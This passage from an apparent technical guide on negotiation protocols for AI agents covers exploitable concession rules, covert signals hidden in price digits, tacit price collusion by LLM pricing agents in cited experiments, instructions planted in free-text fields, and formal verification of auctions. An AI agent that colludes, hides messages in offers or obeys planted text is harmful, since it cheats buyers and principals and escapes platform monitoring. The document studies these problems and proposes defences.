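An agent that splits the difference gives in even faster. If the seller's agent stays at $99, the buyer's agent raises its offer from $65 to $82, then $90.50, then $94.75, closing seven-eighths of the gap in three moves.

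A more complicated formula may not be much safer. In the earlier example of conceding by the clock, the buyer's agent bid $65.35 at time 1, $68.15 at time 3 and $73.75 at time 5, with a deadline at time 10. A seller's agent that recognises the type of formula can use these three bids to work out the three unknowns (the starting point, the pace and the limit). The bids fit a start of $65 plus 35 cents times the square of the time, which reaches a limit of $100 at the deadline. By waiting for the bid at time 9, the seller's agent can get $93.35 instead of the $74 it settled for in that example.

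Ending negotiations at random does little to prevent this. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of ending the sale after each refusal, and the buyer's agent again adds $4 a round. The seller's agent still does best to wait for the tenth offer, $96, or the eleventh, which is worth the same to it on average. The negotiation reaches the tenth offer only 39% of the time, so the rule loses most of the deals and hardly protects the buyer in the rest.

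A better defence is for the buyer's agent to concede only when the other side does. If the seller's agent starts at $100 and each side matches the other's concessions of $4, they meet at $80. This risks deadlock, because two such agents may each wait for the other to move. One unconditional concession at the start reduces the risk. The warning sign in the log is a long run of concessions from one side only, which the principal's own software can count and stop during the negotiation.

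### Stalling and racing

Stalling works when delay hurts one side more than the other. If the buyer needs the camera for a wedding on Saturday, the seller's agent can use the full time allowed for each reply and lower its price by one cent a turn. The agent is following a rule that every offer must improve on the last, but by Friday evening the buyer has to accept the seller's latest price.

The log shows replies just inside the time limit, tiny concessions and then a large move at the end. A slow model or a principal who approves each price personally can also cause late replies. The pattern is more suspicious if the same agent answers within seconds when its own side is in a hurry.

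A minimum concession prevents one-cent moves, but it forces out an agent that is already close to its limit. A randomised deadline makes it risky to save the real offer for last. If the program ends the negotiation after one of the final five turns, each equally likely, an agent that waits for the last turn gets to use it only one time in five. But a random deadline will also end some negotiations just before two honest agents would have agreed, and the platform must choose the final turn in a way that neither side can predict or influence.

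A seller could also gain an unfair advantage by replying before its rivals, since the agents in Magentic Marketplace favoured the first proposal to arrive. A platform can hold all proposals until a set time and then show them in random order, though every buyer then has to wait until that time.

### Probing for a limit

An agent can also use offers to find the other side's reservation price. Suppose a buyer's program answers each quote with a colour, as Maersk's does, and the colour turns green at the buyer's limit. A supplier that knows the limit to within $64 can find it to the nearest dollar with six quotes, by always testing the middle of the remaining range. The log would show quotes that each move up or down by half the previous distance, followed by a final one just inside the limit.

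If every quote is binding, the supplier can't keep testing prices after the buyer's program accepts one, because that acceptance closes the deal. But the supplier can still start high and come down a dollar at a time until the program accepts, so the buyer pays almost its full limit. The rules therefore also need to restrict the number of quotes. With only three, the supplier has to lower its price in larger steps and risks losing the deal. An honest supplier can also lose a deal under this rule if its third quote is a few dollars too high.

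Limits on the number of quotes fail if the supplier can return under another name or let a negotiation lapse and open a new one. The platform therefore has to count quotes for each principal and item, across all that principal's agents. A buyer's program could also vary its cut-off price slightly at random. This makes the cut-off harder for the supplier to work out, but the program will refuse some prices that its principal would have accepted.

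### Pretended preferences

When the schema has several terms, an agent can demand payment for giving up something its side does not value. Suppose an early handover is worth $10 to the camera's buyer, and the seller does not mind when she hands it over. Her agent offers the camera for $80 in two weeks or $88 tomorrow. If the buyer takes it tomorrow, he pays $8 for a concession that costs the seller nothing. If he waits, the two sides together lose the $10.

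Neither offer contains a false statement. If the protocol asks agents to rank their terms, though, the seller's agent can lie outright by calling the handover date critical. Either way, a platform can compare how the same seller priced that term in other sales. A seller who charges for an early handover only when the buyer seems to need it is probably bluffing. But she may instead have been away one week and home the next. The comparison also requires the platform to keep a detailed record of what each party wants.

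If most people do not care about the term, fixing it in the schema is simpler. This stops agents from bluffing about the term, but also from trading it when it does matter.

### Signals in the digits

A price can carry a message in the digits that barely affect its value. The clearest example comes from an American auction of mobile-phone spectrum that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. All the licences stayed open for bidding until a round passed without a new bid on any of them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published every bid and the bidder's name.

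*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes USWest and McLeod competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. After several rounds of competing bids, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder since round 24. USWest used the last three digits to signal that it was retaliating for McLeod's bids on Rochester. McLeod had to raise its earlier bid by $58,000 to retake Waterloo, and it bid for Rochester once more. USWest then bid $62,378 on another licence for which McLeod was the highest bidder, raised its own bid for Rochester, and won it.

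In information theory, one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Two free decimal digits have 100 possible values, so they carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per offer. Three digits carry about 10 bits, which is enough to name one of 493 markets, since that takes 9. In a camera sale with prices in cents, an agent could spell out a 14-letter word in the last two digits of ten offers without changing any price by as much as a dollar.

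An agent can hide a signal in the other fields of an offer as well as in the price. An expiry time that can be any second within an hour carries almost 12 bits, and a message identifier that the agent chooses itself can carry more. The server should therefore assign the identifiers and offer only a few expiry times.

A code hidden in the digits of an offer works only if the recipient knows how to read it. It is therefore a poor way to plant instructions in a stranger's agent, but it works well for rivals who want to coordinate or for two copies of one model trying to recognise each other.

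Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for signs of punishment. Their program looked for a bidder that had just been outbid on one licence, and that then outbid the same rival in a market where it had shown no recent interest and returned to the contested licence within two rounds. After round 40 the program flagged 559 bids. After examining these and searching separately for market numbers, the researchers counted 37 episodes of retaliation. The evidence is circumstantial, and they warn that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

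Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On the two groups of licences with less competition, they paid about $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for differences between markets, but the six may also have been better bidders in other ways. Prices on the individual licences won by signalling were hardly lower than expected, perhaps because bidders punished each other only where competition was already fierce. The threat of punishment may have lowered prices elsewhere.

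The FCC fined one bidder $650,000 and changed the rules so that bidders chose from nine fixed increments instead of typing a price. A choice among nine increments carries only 3.2 bits, and a bidder who picks a larger one to send a signal has to raise its bid by a meaningful amount. But bidders can retaliate without a code. Retaliation succeeded in 7 of 14 episodes without market numbers in the bids and in 12 of 23 with them. Hiding the bidders' names would make it harder to know whom to punish, though bidders would also learn less from seeing which rivals valued a licence.

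### What a round price reveals

Digits can also carry information that helps both sides. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that eBay items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Sellers who chose round prices were more willing to accept a given offer, so buyers were right to read the price as a sign of flexibility.

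The difference might have come from the goods rather than the round prices. To test this, Backus and colleagues looked at British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site. A price of £200 is round to a British buyer, but an American buyer sees it converted into an uneven number of dollars. They compared how the two groups responded to the same listings and found that roundness itself had an effect.

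Some sellers accept the lower offers that come with a round asking price because they are more likely to make a sale. Suppose a precise asking price leads to a sale at $80 half the time, and a round one leads to a sale at $72 60% of the time. A seller who will accept no less than $60 gains $10 on average from the precise price and $7.20 from the round one. A seller with a limit of $20 gains $30 from the precise price and $31.20 from the round one. Because only sellers with low limits benefit from looking eager, a round price is a believable signal that the seller is eager.

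An agent that tends to offer round numbers for no particular reason creates a risk for its principal, because the counterpart may take them as a sign of weakness.

Larger price steps remove most of these signals, including the useful ones, so a seller who wants to show that she is eager would need a separate yes-or-no field. The direct loss from larger steps is small. If prices must be multiples of $5, a buyer who would pay up to $84 and a seller who wants at least $81 can't trade, because no allowed price lies between their limits. In the market where both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, this happens to one pair in 40, and the lost deals are worth $1.67 on average. The total loss is 0.25% of the possible gains with $5 steps and 1% with $10 steps.

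### Collusion without messages

Sellers can also keep prices high together without any code. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but they could not exchange messages. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

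If each firm chose its best response to the other's price in a single period, both would charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist owning both firms would charge $1.92. GPT-4 agents consistently ended up above the competitive price. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79, so a more capable model did not solve the problem.

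The wording of the instructions mattered a good deal. GPT-4 agents charged more when instructed not to undermine profitability than when reminded that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had the first time. The concern was reasonable, because the agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several periods.

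Other experiments had similar results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents settled at about $1.80 in all ten runs, 22% above the competitive price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. These experiments used simple simulated markets with very few sellers, while real markets have changing costs and new competitors.

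Sealed bids do not prevent collusion if the same bidders keep meeting. Fish and colleagues also ran repeated auctions in which two GPT-4 agents valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. When the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, so the seller of a $100 camera would have received about $77. The seller would have received almost $99 when the prompt instead stressed that higher bids win more often.

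In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. Without them, 76% of runs with the profit-focused prompt ended above the competitive price, but few reached the monopoly level. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate the problem. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller with random prices had the strongest effect.

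Both stronger remedies are harder to use outside a simulation. An authority that charges damages has to estimate what the competitive price would have been. A platform that introduces its own seller needs real goods to sell and may lose money on them. Publishing fewer past prices is easier and makes it harder for sellers to punish one another, but it leaves buyers with less to compare.

A platform can look for collusion in a log by testing whether each seller's price follows its rivals' previous prices. The test has to allow for costs, because honest sellers' prices also move together when their costs change. Sellers have little opportunity to collude in a single camera sale, but the risk is greater when the same few suppliers quote to the same buyer every month. Removing text still helps there, since Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which agents that could communicate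 by means other than prices used them to collude.

### False bidders and dishonest auctioneers

In the earlier second-price auction, the buyer with a $100 limit won the camera for $85. If the seller had bid $95 under a false name, the buyer would have paid $95. This is called a shill bid, and it is risky for the seller because a false bid of $105 would have won her own camera and lost the sale.

A shill account tends to bid on one seller's goods, often comes second, and rarely completes a purchase, but an unlucky collector may have the same record. Identity checks can link each agent to a verified principal and ban bids on that principal's own goods. These checks cost money, discourage people who want privacy, and do not catch a friend who bids on the seller's behalf. Requiring a deposit makes false names more expensive but also keeps out some honest bidders.

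An auctioneer that receives sealed bids privately can falsely tell the winner that the second-highest bid was $99, and no bidder has enough information to contradict it. *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder would detect. The paper shows that an auction designed to earn the seller as much as possible can have any two of these properties, but not all three: being credible, taking only one round of sealed bids, and making honest bidding a dominant strategy.

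If the winner pays its own bid, the auctioneer cannot raise the price by inventing a second bid. One sealed round is then enough, but bidders have to guess how far below their limits to bid. In an ascending auction, honest bidding remains safe because each bidder stays in until the price reaches that bidder's limit.

The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer does not know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose the camera's seller, to whom it is worth $60, runs the auction herself with a minimum price of $80, and buyers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. When the second-last buyer leaves at $85, she can sell for a certain gain of $25. If she pretends that someone else is still bidding and continues to $90, the remaining buyer has a two-thirds chance of staying, and her average gain falls to $20. She therefore does better by selling at $85. However,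 an ascending auction takes many messages, and bidders who can see each other's bids can use their own to signal and retaliate.

Publishing all the bids after a sealed auction would also let bidders check the price, but it would reveal their limits and give colluding bidders the record they need to punish anyone who broke their agreement.

### Text that returns through a field

A schema can also accidentally let free text back in, along with any instructions planted in it. LLM-X's conditions field could do this, and so could a product description, a delivery note or even an agent's display name, if it accepts arbitrary text.

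Replacing each text field with a fixed list, a number or a reference that the platform can look up restricts agents to what the schema's author anticipated. This is safer than limiting the length of the text or searching it for suspicious phrases. A length limit can still allow "accept any offer", which has only 16 characters, and a search catches careless attacks but misses reworded ones.

Some goods need a written description, such as a used camera with a scratch that no list covers. A separate program can read the seller's text and return only typed answers, such as whether the lens has a scratch, so that the agent making offers never receives the text itself. An instruction planted in the text may still make the reading program give a wrong answer, but it cannot make that program accept a price. The buyer pays for the extra step and may miss a detail that fits none of the permitted answers,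 so the buyer should probably read the description of an expensive item personally.

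## Proving that the protocol does what it should

A proof covers every case that a model of the protocol allows, including message orders that nobody thought to test.

A designer can prove two kinds of property. The first kind depends only on the message rules, whatever the parties want. For example, a designer can prove that every negotiation ends, that no agent waits for a message that can never come (a deadlock), and that the two sides never record different deals. The second kind concerns incentives, for example that honest bidding is a best choice or that each side can avoid a deal that is worse than none. Proving incentive properties also requires a description of what each party values.

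A protocol can pass a check that it always ends with one clear deal and fail a check that its rules are worth using, or the reverse. A program that sells every camera to the first bidder for $1 always ends with one clear deal, but no owner would use it. A second-price auction rewards honest bidding, but faulty software could still announce two winners.

### Checking every order of messages

A model checker is a program that takes a property and a description of a system, written as a set of states and the steps between them. It works through every state the system can reach. *Automated Game Analysis via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge, 2005) explains that the checker either confirms the property or returns a counter-example, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

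Plain alternating offers fail the simplest check, which is whether every negotiation ends, because two agents can refuse each other's offers forever. A limit of ten rounds fixes this. The bargaining protocol in *Modeling and Verification of a Multi-Agent Argumentation System using NuSMV* (2012) instead forbids agents from proposing the same deal twice. This also makes every negotiation end if the number of possible deals is finite, but the earlier camera schema allows 50,001 prices, so a negotiation could take many rounds.

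A less obvious fault appears when an acceptance crosses a withdrawal. Suppose the buyer's offer of $78 has reached the seller's agent. The seller's agent may accept it, and the buyer's agent may withdraw it until an acceptance arrives. Each agent records the result as soon as it sends its message and ignores anything that arrives later. These rules produce nine states:

| State | Buyer's record | Seller's record | Still in transit | Possible next states |
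|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Open | Nothing | 2, 3 |
| 2 | Open | Deal | Acceptance | 4, 5 |
| 3 | No deal | Open | Withdrawal | 5, 6 |
| 4 | Deal | Deal | Nothing | End |
| 5 | No deal | Deal | Both messages | 7, 8 |
| 6 | No deal | No deal | Nothing | End |
| 7 | No deal | Deal | Withdrawal | 9 |
| 8 | No deal | Deal | Acceptance | 9 |
| 9 | No deal | Deal | Nothing | End |

The property to check is that one side never records a deal while the other records none. The protocol violates this property in two steps, from state 1 to 2 to 5, when the seller's agent accepts and the buyer's agent then withdraws before the acceptance arrives. The buyer may then buy another camera while the seller turns other buyers away. A tester who runs both agents on one computer, where messages arrive almost instantly, might never see this failure.

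Letting a server decide by order of arrival fixes the fault, as long as neither agent records anything until the server announces the result. This version has 28 states, and the two agents' records match in all four final states. However, both agents now depend on the server. If the model also allows messages to get lost, the checker finds another fault, because an agent that never receives the announcement waits forever. The server therefore has to resend the announcement until the agent acknowledges it.

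The number of states can grow very quickly. To check a ban on taking back concessions, the model must store each side's latest offer, and 50,001 prices allow 2.5 billion pairs. Designers therefore leave out details that don't affect the property being checked, such as the price when checking for the crossing fault. For the ban, a model with five prices would probably reveal most mistakes, but it could miss one that occurs only at a particular price.

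Some model checkers also calculate probabilities. Ballarini and colleagues modelled a buyer and a seller who conceded at fixed speeds and were more likely to accept better offers. When both conceded at the same slow speed, the average price was near the middle of the range between their limits. When the buyer conceded ten times as fast as the seller, the average price was about 80% of the way from the seller's limit to the buyer's. *Alternating Offers Protocol*, by the same researchers, includes the model's code and concludes that conceding slowly is better in general. That conclusion is an extrapolation, because each calculation covers only one pair of strategies.

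### What analyses of the Contract Net found

There are several formal analyses of the Contract Net, the protocol the camera shop used to invite bids from couriers. *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) identifies a deadlock in a published diagram of the protocol. If every courier refuses to bid, the shop's agent can neither finish nor issue a new call, because both steps require at least one proposal. The diagram also allows the shop's agent to accept and reject the same proposal, or to accept one from a courier that has not bid.

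Paurobally and colleagues wrote a corrected version with a timeout in formal logic. They proved that it always ends and that the shop and each courier then agree on whether the courier did the job. The proof assumes that agents are sincere, believe each other and always reply, and that every message arrives, which is a lot to assume of competing firms. *Specification and Analysis of the Contract Net Protocol Based on State Machine* (Itabashi, Haramoto and colleagues, 2002) adds time to its model to study how deadlocks arise and how to avoid them.

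*Modelling and Analysing the Contract Net Protocol* (Billington, Gupta and Gallasch, 2008) checks a version with provisional decisions. The couriers send first bids, and the shop's agent provisionally chooses a courier. That courier sends a final bid while the others may improve theirs, and the shop's agent then confirms its choice or picks another courier. The model has 15 states with one bidder, 934 with three and 63,542 with five. The largest check took 21 minutes.

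Billington and colleagues checked the protocol with up to five bidders. In every final state, either nobody had a contract or the shop and exactly one courier had both recorded one. They expect this to hold for any number of bidders. However, they assumed that every bidder always bids, which excludes the case that caused the deadlock in the earlier diagram.

Billington and colleagues also found that the negotiation can reach an end from every state. It may still go on forever, because the shop's agent can keep provisionally rejecting bids and asking for new ones. They rule this out by assuming that no agent repeats this step forever. But a shop that gets a lower price each time has good reason to repeat it, so a practical version needs a limit on the number of rounds.

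These checks leave out prices, since the order of messages does not depend on them. *Verification of Relational Multiagent Systems with Data Types (Extended Version)* (2014) shows how to represent the Contract Net with the proposed prices stored as data. A designer would need such a representation to check that the cheapest bidder wins.

### What an agent can guarantee

Almost no protocol can guarantee that every sale is for $60 or more, because the seller's agent might accept $50 by mistake. A designer can only make sure that the agent is able to avoid selling for less. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which can express this kind of property. An ATL formula states that an agent or group of agents has a strategy that secures a result whatever everyone else does.

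In the camera sale, either agent can guarantee that there is no deal, but only the two together can guarantee a deal. Suppose a new rule treated silence at the deadline as acceptance. The buyer's agent could then offer $10 so late that no refusal could arrive in time. The seller's agent would have no strategy that prevents a loss, and an ATL check would reveal this.

The check must consider only strategies that an agent could follow with the information it has. If the seller's agent could see the buyer's limit, it could always ask for exactly that amount and never miss a worthwhile sale. It can't see the limit, so it can't guarantee this.

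Incentive properties depend on comparing two strategies against the same opponent, which ATL has no direct way to do. Strategy Logic allows this comparison because its formulas can refer to particular strategies. It can express that two strategies are in equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. It can also express that honest bidding is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other agents do. Checking such formulas can take far more computation than checking ATL formulas.

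Researchers have applied these logics to auctions. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) introduces a logic for auctions that reward buyers for telling their contacts about the sale. A designer can use it to check what competing sellers can achieve, which earlier work on these auctions had not covered.

### Auctions checked by machine

A basic model checker needs a finite model, whereas an auction should work for any number of bidders and any bids. Sometimes a designer can simplify the problem. For example, a bidder in a second-price auction only needs to consider the highest rival bid, however many rivals there are. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes a check that used two simplifications to verify, in a quarter of a second, that honest bidding is best for any number of bidders.

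A more general method is to write a mathematical proof and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) does this for an extension of the second-price auction to several items. The auction chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total for everyone else.

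They proved three things about this auction:

1. Every valid set of bids produces an outcome.
2. The outcome never allocates an item twice or one that the seller does not have, and no payment is negative.
3. The same bids, with the same random numbers for breaking ties, never produce two different outcomes.

They also wrote a step-by-step procedure for finding the winners, proved that it matches the ordinary definition, and had the proof assistant generate a working program from it. This avoids the mistakes programmers commonly make when turning a correct design into software.

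One of their examples shows that the three properties can all hold while the seller earns nothing. Suppose one buyer bids $100 for the camera and lens together, and two others each bid $100 for either item alone. The two single-item buyers win one item each, with a tie-break deciding who gets which. Despite the $100 bid for the pair, each winner pays nothing, because the other bidders would get $100 of value in total whether or not that winner took part.

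The proof by Caminati and colleagues starts from the bids and leaves out what the items are worth to the bidders, so it does not show that bidders do best by reporting their true values. *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (Barthe, Gaboardi and Gallego Arias, 2014) presents a method for proving such properties. The method compares two runs of the same auction program in which the rivals' bids are identical. The bidder reports its true value in the first run and any other value in the second. The auction is truthful if the bidder never gains more in the second run. Programmers write this condition into the program's types, which are labels that a checker verifies, and an automatic solver then tests whether the program satisfies it.

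Barthe and colleagues argue that bidders who don't believe honesty is best may shade their bids even when it is. A machine-checked proof lets them rely on the claim without understanding auction theory.

*Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) presents the first machine-checked proof that honest bidding is best in the multi-item auction that Caminati and colleagues had studied. It also verifies a general method for building mechanisms in which honesty is best on average if the others are honest too.

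### Auditing a published list of rules

A proof is only as good as the property it proves. Several of the invariants that Albayaydh and Zhao wrote for alternating offers would fail a check against ordinary bargaining, including the limit on the two sides' combined shares. The table tests all four on the two firms that divide machine hours and storage shelves:

| Printed rule | Test case | Result if read literally |
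|---|---|---|
| Each offer's turn number is one higher than the last message's | One firm sends both turn 3 and turn 4 | Allowed |
| The two latest shares of any good add up to at most 100% | One firm asks for 80% of the hours, the other for 50% | Second offer rejected |
| No agent makes itself a worse offer twice in a row without a reason code | One firm asks for 80% of everything, then 70%, then 60% | Third offer rejected |
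| The deadline never changes | One firm tries to extend it | Rejected, as intended |

The second rule forbids conflicting demands, so if a furniture maker's agent opens by asking for everything, the wholesaler's agent can only ask for nothing, accept or leave. The rule would make sense if each offer listed what both sides receive, but the format defines the values as the "share to sender". The protocol doesn't need the rule, because if the furniture maker asks for 80% of the hours, the offer already implies 20% for the wholesaler. The checker only has to confirm that each share lies between 0 and 100%.

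The third rule blocks steady concessions, since a concession is normally an offer that is worse for its sender. An agent could get around this by giving a reason code, but the listed fields of an offer don't include one. The checker also often can't determine whether an offer breaks the rule. Suppose the furniture maker's agent first asks for 100 hours and 20 shelves, then for 90 hours and 45 shelves. If the firm values an hour at $2 and a shelf at $1, its gain rises from $220 to $225, but the checker can't determine that without access to those private values.

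The list also omits a necessary rule. An acceptance must refer to an offer, but nothing requires that offer to be the latest one or to come from the other side.

Albayaydh and Zhao's sample program omits the checking function, so it does not show exactly how they applied these rules. It does show that the checker examines only the first agent's messages. All 60 of their negotiations with the checker on ended in agreement, but this does not show that the rules are harmless, because an agent that cannot make a counter-demand can still accept an offer.

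The sample program may have another fault. It treats every accepted offer as the first agent's share, even when the second agent made the offer. If the wholesaler's agent asked for all the shelves and no hours, and the furniture maker's agent accepted, the firms would have the best division, worth $400. Unless the missing code corrects for this, the program would score the opposite division, worth $200.

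Their auction format has a similar gap. Each bidder sends its bid with a hash, a short code calculated from the bid and a secret random number. The bidder later reveals the random number so everyone can check that the bid did not change. But the auctioneer sees the bid at the start and could use it to invent a profitable second bid. If bidders sent only the hash until bidding closed, the auctioneer would have to commit to any false bid before seeing the real ones. It could still commit to several false bids and reveal only the most useful, so any bidder that does not reveal its bid should also lose a deposit.

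### Checking messages as they arrive

Proofs about a model do not stop an agent from sending a bad message during a real negotiation, so Albayaydh and Zhao place a program between the agents to catch such messages. The program sends back messages that break a firm rule, adds a warning to valid messages that look like mistakes before forwarding them, and records every message and the result of each check.

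In Albayaydh and Zhao's description, an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one prompts a warning. This is more sensible than the printed invariant, which would block the second such offer in a row.

A runtime checker works with any agent, however its developer built it, and has to examine only the negotiation taking place. It cannot detect whether some other order of messages would cause a deadlock, so it does not replace a model checker. It can even cause a deadlock if it keeps returning an agent's message and the agent keeps sending the same one. The rules should therefore limit how many corrections each side gets. Albayaydh and Zhao did not measure the delay the checker adds.

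The operator of the checker also learns a lot about both sides. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that the checker could help an attacker look for gaps in a counterpart's software, and they recommend developing the rules openly.

### What a proof leaves open

An agent may not bid honestly even when honest bidding is provably its best strategy. In Albayaydh and Zhao's second-price auctions, one model bid its true value every time and the other almost never did. If a principal changes the model behind its agent, the agent's behaviour may change completely even though the proof still holds.

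A proof also doesn't show that the inputs are accurate. If the buyer's limit is $100 but its agent enters $120 by mistake, and the seller's agent enters $100, a midpoint rule will correctly set the price at $110. The program would count this as a $10 gain for the buyer, although the buyer has actually lost $10. Similarly, a proof about payments can't show whether the seller's camera has a working battery.

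People also have to write the definitions that the proof relies on, and these can be wrong even when every step of the proof is right. Caminati and colleagues note that an expert must confirm that the formal description matches what the designer meant. An easy way to start is to try the description on a few ordinary cases, such as 80% against 50%.

A proof covers only the behaviour in the model. A model of a single auction usually leaves out sellers who bid under a second name and couriers who agree their prices by telephone. The server's operator could also run unverified code. If the operator publishes the code and the signed messages, the agents can recalculate the result themselves, but in a sealed-bid auction publishing the messages would reveal everyone's bids.

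## Testing structured offers against free text

Designers need experiments to find out how many deals a language model will lose when it can no longer write to its counterpart, because this can't be proved from the protocol alone. The same agents have to face the same negotiations with and without text. The few comparisons so far suggest that text matters little on average, but they remove it in different ways, measure different things, and don't include attackers.

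### Supply contracts with and without messages

Liang and Xu ran the largest of these comparisons. A seller who makes a product for $30 a unit bargained with a buyer who resells it for $60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Demand averaged either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knew which. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of themselves. Each model played 240 negotiations with a message beside every offer and another 240 with only numbers and accept-or-reject decisions, for a total of 2,160 negotiations per format.

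| Models | Agreement, text / numbers only | Efficiency, text / numbers only | Rounds, text / numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 98.9% / 96.4% | 95.4% / 92.8% | 2.98 / 3.15 |
| Flagship | 100% / 100% | 98.9% / 98.3% | 3.25 / 3.23 |
| Middle tier | 99.9% / 98.8% | 96.4% / 92.5% | 2.93 / 3.39 |
| Cheapest or oldest | 96.8% / 90.6% | 91.0% / 87.7% | 2.75 / 2.81 |

Without text, failed negotiations rose from 24 to about 78. The flagship models still reached a deal every time and lost only 0.6 points of efficiency.

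Two of the nine models account for almost 90% of the net loss in efficiency. Without text, GPT-4o-mini fell from 84.6% to 74.7%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 96.1% to 85.7%. The other seven lost 0.4 points on average, and two of those did slightly better without text. The overall loss of 2.6 points is therefore a poor estimate of the loss for any particular model. It is unclear why these two lost so much more than the others. GPT-4o-mini does not reason at length before it answers, which might make it more dependent on its messages, but Qwen3-32B does.

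Removing text also changed who got the surplus. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, which would lower the price in the camera sale from $83.24 to $79.48. With GPT-4o-mini, the buyer's share rose from 39.8% to 64.1%. It fell from 51.4% to 45.9% with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, and fell slightly with Gemini-3-Pro. The other five models showed no detectable change. Because these shifts partly cancel out, the buyer's average share barely changed, from 53.5% to 54.8%. A platform that switches off messages may therefore hurt sellers who use one company's model and buyers who use another's, even if total efficiency stays the same.

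### Delay, loss-making deals and differences between companies

Most of Liang and Xu's other results come from negotiations with text. They help to put the effect of removing it in proportion.

The agents negotiated slowly and kept only 66.2% of the possible surplus after the discount factors in the prompts were applied, compared with 96.4% for the theoretical benchmark. Liang and Xu treat this discounting as a stress test, since a round between language models takes seconds and seldom costs a real firm 10% of a deal. The wording of the prompt affected the pace more than the message channel did. When both sides were equally patient, deleting every mention of discounting lengthened negotiations from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 and left efficiency almost unchanged.

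Loss-making deals came mainly from two models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its agreements) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the cheapest tier, was 2.9%. In about four-fifths of all loss-making deals, a buyer paid more than it could expect to earn.

The buyer's calculation is harder than the seller's. The seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit, while the buyer has to account for uncertain demand. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with an average of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80. It can't sell more than 80 when demand is high, but it sells fewer when demand is low, so its expected sales are only about 76 units. Its expected revenue is $4,561, compared with $4,800 if it sold all 80. If the buyer pays $4,700, it would make $100 by selling every unit, but on average it would lose $139. Liang and Xu's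 comparison of the two formats does not cover loss-making deals, so it remains unclear whether removing text makes them more common.

The division of the surplus depended heavily on which company made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, buyers got 91%, which could reflect either strong buying or weak selling. Games against other companies' models helped to separate the two. As a seller to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus, whereas Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer.

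These mixed games all allowed messages, and the main comparison always changed both sides together. Neither shows how removing text would affect a firm whose agent will meet other companies' models.

### A house sale between people and between models

*LLM Rationalis?* compares four OpenAI models with human negotiators. The task was to agree on a price for a house with an asking price of $240,000, which the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. Both sides knew the house's details and recent prices for similar homes nearby. The human results came from an earlier experiment, and each model negotiated the same sale against a copy of itself.

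| Negotiators | Median price, text | Median price, numbers only | Turns, text / numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 5.6 / 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 6.2 / 5.6 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 5.8 / 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.0 / 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 / 4.9 |

People split the surplus equally in both formats. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000 with or without text, which left the seller with none of the surplus. No median differed by more than $500 between the formats.

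These figures need some caution. A median leaves out failed negotiations, and it can stay the same while many individual prices change. The reported spread of prices also differs between the buyer's and the seller's results, although both should describe the same deals. All four models are small and were already old by 2026.

Facts in the prompt had a much larger effect than the message channel. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how good an alternative to a deal one or both sides had, and how much time. They ran each version with and without the details of the house and nearby sales. The agents could write whatever they liked, but GPT-4.1-mini's median price was still $5,000 to $8,800 lower without the details in all six versions.

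### When an informative message hurts its reader

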